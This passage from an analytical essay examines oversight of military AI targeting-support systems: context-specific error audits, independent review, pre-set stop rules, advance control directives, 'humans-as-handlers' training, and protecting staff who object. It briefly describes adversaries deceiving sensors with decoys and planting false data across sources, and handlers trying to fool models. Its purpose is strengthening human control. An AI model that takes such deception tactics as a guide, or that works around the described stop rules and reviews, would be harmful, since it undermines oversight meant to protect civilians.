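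The records should show the context of each output. Suppose 20 of the 100 audited outputs concern rented buildings and contain 5 of the 6 errors. The system is wrong in 25% of those cases and only about 1% of the others. Staff who saw only the overall error rate of 6% would trust the system too much on rented buildings and too little on everything else. Twenty cases are too few to be sure, so the auditor should next take a larger sample of rented buildings.

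The records must also let investigators see why something went wrong. War on the Rocks mentions the review of the mistaken 2021 American strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The force will find it much harder to learn from a mistake if nobody can follow how the system reached its nomination.

Three of ten Pentagon officials told government auditors they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI project after deployment, KJZZ reports. The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were in early stages. But without monitoring, a force has to keep using the error rate from the original tests, however much conditions have changed.

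### Who reviews, and who can restrict the system?

The people who decide challenges shouldn't depend on the system's success. An officer whose promotion depends on the number of target nominations has a reason to reject objections, as does the system's supplier. A reviewer in the same headquarters can be independent enough if someone outside the targeting staff writes her performance report and she has her own access to the data.

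One weakness of American oversight of military AI is its lack of independence. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit agency, a single office has principal responsibility both for developing and deploying AI across the Pentagon and for overseeing its responsible use. That office used to report to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Its staff may be conscientious, but the office has an interest in getting AI into use.

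The Pentagon's AI oversight office is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that it had filled three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division by February 2026. The department listed 378 uses of AI around then. The division writes guidance and leaves most of the implementation to the services, so its three staff would not have reviewed individual targets anyway. But a working council meant to help the services share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. A force that wants 60 trained reviewers can't expect this office to supply or supervise them.

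Someone must also be able to restrict the system when the results are bad. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Individual commanders can stop using a system, but nobody is required to decide whether its use should continue.

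A stop rule needn't switch off the whole platform. In the case of the rented buildings, the force could set three limits in advance:

- If the estimated error rate exceeds 5%, every nomination of a rented building needs a second source.
- If it exceeds 15%, the system may no longer nominate rented buildings.
- If a strike kills civilians because of a wrong nomination, the system stops nominating that kind of target until an independent auditor has found the cause.

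At 25%, the system could no longer label rented buildings but could still label tanks. People should debate the exact limits before the operation, because a commander who sets them afterwards may choose whichever ones let the work continue.

### Control directives

The audit model specifies how to measure errors but not what the force promised to do with the system. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes writing those promises down. She starts from the premise that trust between people and military AI can be a contract, and that the contract must be explicit. Trusting a system then means believing that it will stay within the contract's terms.

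Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide which treatments doctors may give if they can no longer choose for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous system that people may be unable to contact or keep up with. Lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators would first work through scenarios with the commander in simulation. They would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, until people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol.

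Devitt suggests including nine things: a description of the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and records for later review. Subordinates who work alongside the system may have a duty to watch it and intervene.

She wrote this for autonomous weapons, but a directive could also cover a decision support system. It might allow the software to nominate a building only if someone has confirmed the building's use within the past six months. The officer with the 14-month-old tenancy record could then show that the nomination broke the directive's terms, without having to prove that the warehouse was civilian. The directive would also give a reviewer a fixed standard, which many of the older procedures lack.

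The medical precedent offers limited encouragement. Devitt herself cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that no conversation could cover. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind and that people can limit what it does. That answers only part of the problem, because conditions in the war can still change, and a directive written for open desert, for example, is of little help once the unit has moved into a town.

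Her list also doesn't include an error rate at which the directive would lapse. Planners may use the results of one operation to write the next directive, but a force would also want a way to withdraw its trust mid-campaign. And if the directive includes the commander's attitude to risk, a reckless commander could write a low value for L into the contract, so someone with authority over the commander should have to approve it.

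### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, doubts that written instructions are enough. He compares an opaque AI system to a military dog. The dog's handler can't see into its mind and may know far less about dogs in general than an animal psychologist, but has worked with this dog for years and senses when it is about to misbehave. Wood thinks trust in AI should likewise rest more on familiarity than on transparency.

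Under the "humans-as-handlers" approach, the people who will use a system take part in its training. They learn what data it has seen and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler is responsible for halting a strike that they judge would endanger too many civilians. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in retraining the system.

Having staff try to fool the model would give them better grounds for challenging it. An analyst who had fooled it with an empty depot, for example, would know what to look for. It would also let analysts help correct the system after a challenge, a task most procedures leave to the developers.

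Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits, because a frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while an error in networked software can spread to many platforms and may indicate a wider fault. When staff confirm one wrong nomination, they should therefore search for others with the same cause. Wood also worries about people becoming attached to these systems, and repeats a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Such attachment may make people less reliable judges of a system's faults.

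An analyst also needs feedback if familiarity with a model is to improve her judgement. A dog handler quickly sees whether the dog has found the explosive, but an analyst may never learn whether a building was a depot. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people who received no feedback often deferred to random advice. An analyst who used a model for years without learning the results could develop strong feelings about it without getting any better at judging it. A force could test those feelings by asking her to mark the outputs she distrusts before an audit. If, for example, 30% of the marked outputs are wrong and only 3% of the rest, the trust model should take her intuition into account.

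Applying the approach to all of Maven's 100,000 users would be hard, because they can't all attend a model's training and suppliers train commercial language models long before the armed forces receive them. A few handlers in each headquarters might be realistic. The handlers shouldn't also be the independent reviewers, because Wood makes them responsible for the system's mistakes, which gives them a reason to overlook some. He calls his proposal a sketch and reports no test of it.

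Drawing on research by Malle and Ullman, he points out that "trust" covers several things, including whether a system is capable, reliable and ethical. This applies to any trust model. A system that holds back when civilians are near will strike fewer targets, so it may look less reliable than a reckless one. A single trust score would hide this. The force should record wrong nominations separately from missed targets, so that caution doesn't count as failure.

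### Judgements that stay human

The article in War on the Rocks argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgements people should keep, before they fully integrate these systems. It relies on a distinction in British targeting doctrine between the legal adviser, who considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser, who considers whether it should.

In the article's example, intelligence has located a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths. A strike would be lawful, but the building is near a site of great cultural importance, and the man is in secret talks with a faction that may accept a ceasefire. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination, so someone has to weigh the chance of losing him against the near-certain collapse of the talks. An error rate would not help with that decision, because there is no agreed right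 answer to compare the output with.

Like the legal judgements that McFarland reserves for commanders, such decisions should stay outside a trust model's score. However, the article predicts that the limits on AI will change as AI improves, though not uniformly, and that governments will have to trust the technology more than they now like to. Governments that allow such changes should at least require a public decision for each one, or headquarters will change the limits whenever they are short of time.

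Software can also narrow the options before a person judges them, which the article calls a "triage trap". If the software leaves out the ceasefire talks, the commander who authorises the strike will still be exercising human judgement, but on the wrong question. The article suggests using AI as a live red team that continuously tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This might alert the commander to the talks, provided the red team has different data from the original software. But people would need time to read its objections, and the article acknowledges that questioning a machine can use up the time it saves.

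The proposals differ in what should happen after an audit finds an error rate of 7.8%. Under a control directive with a limit of 5%, the system has exceeded the limit and the commander must restrict it. Handlers would try to find the cause and retrain the system, and might know which outputs to avoid in the meantime. An agreement on human judgements would change nothing directly, since people already make those decisions, though they would have good reason to double-check the software's output. A force could sensibly use all three, but only the directive gives an objector a definite breach to cite when time is short.

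### Enemies who provoke challenges

An enemy who learns how a force handles objections will try to exploit the process. If staff pause strikes whenever a photograph shows food lorries, the enemy will park food lorries outside an ammunition depot. Devitt gives the opposite example, in which cardboard wheels cause a sensor to report a truck with 95% confidence. She also warns that an enemy could plant false information in several types of data at once, so that seemingly independent sources all support the same lie.

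In the review rule, such tricks raise f, the chance of overturning a correct output. If the enemy raises f from 0.02 to 0.2 in the first example, the right side increases from 1.19 to 2.9, just below the 3 on the left, and the review becomes almost worthless even though the enemy hasn't touched the AI.

Too many objections could also cause delay. If each case takes 20 minutes, 14 reviewers can handle 42 an hour, so 200 false alarms would occupy them for nearly five hours. Reviewers can limit the delay by requiring evidence, taking the most serious cases first and treating ten posts from one social media account as a single source. Digital signatures can show which device took a photograph and whether anyone has altered it. But they can't reveal a staged scene, because an unaltered photograph of real food lorries would still pass the check.

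Random audits also give some protection against an enemy who provokes challenges about chosen buildings in the hope that the force will lose confidence in a good system, because the enemy can't choose which outputs the auditor will draw. If successful challenges suddenly double while the audited error rate stays the same, someone should find out where the evidence for the challenges is coming from. Reviewers should also re-examine some of the challenges they upheld, since those are the cases in which a deception would have worked.

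A force should not ignore an objection just because it might be an enemy trick. Most people who report that a building is a school will be telling the truth, and a force that is too suspicious of these reports risks bombing a school.

### Staff who are afraid to object

People failing to speak up is probably a more common problem than deception. Devitt expects that people who work with systems too fast for them to follow will feel powerless. They may avoid intervening even when things are going badly, because they fear being blamed for what happens next.

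Officers who judge their staff by how often objections succeed will make this worse. In the first example, with a loss of 100, a review is worthwhile if the output has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. An analyst whose objections are mistaken nine times out of ten is therefore still well worth hearing. If her commander reprimands her after the third mistake, she may not raise her concerns about the fourth building, even though it could be the school.

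A force can't protect every objection, since someone might invent evidence to obstruct an operation. It could promise that nobody will suffer for an objection that states its evidence honestly, and keep the number of failed objections out of performance reports. Anonymous objections would protect people further, but a reviewer couldn't ask an anonymous analyst about her evidence, such as when a photograph was taken. It would usually be better to give her name to the reviewer but withhold it from the targeting staff.

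Commanders can also make objecting part of somebody's job. If an officer has to present the best case against one in ten nominations, chosen at random, nobody will take it as disloyalty, and she may well find errors that others had noticed but not mentioned.

The audit can show where people are keeping quiet. Suppose auditors find that 6% of unchallenged outputs are wrong in each of two headquarters of the same size, but one has challenged 40 outputs and the other none. Staff at the second may fear their commander, be overworked, or not know how to object. Auditors can't tell from the numbers which explanation is right, so someone from outside the headquarters has to ask the staff.
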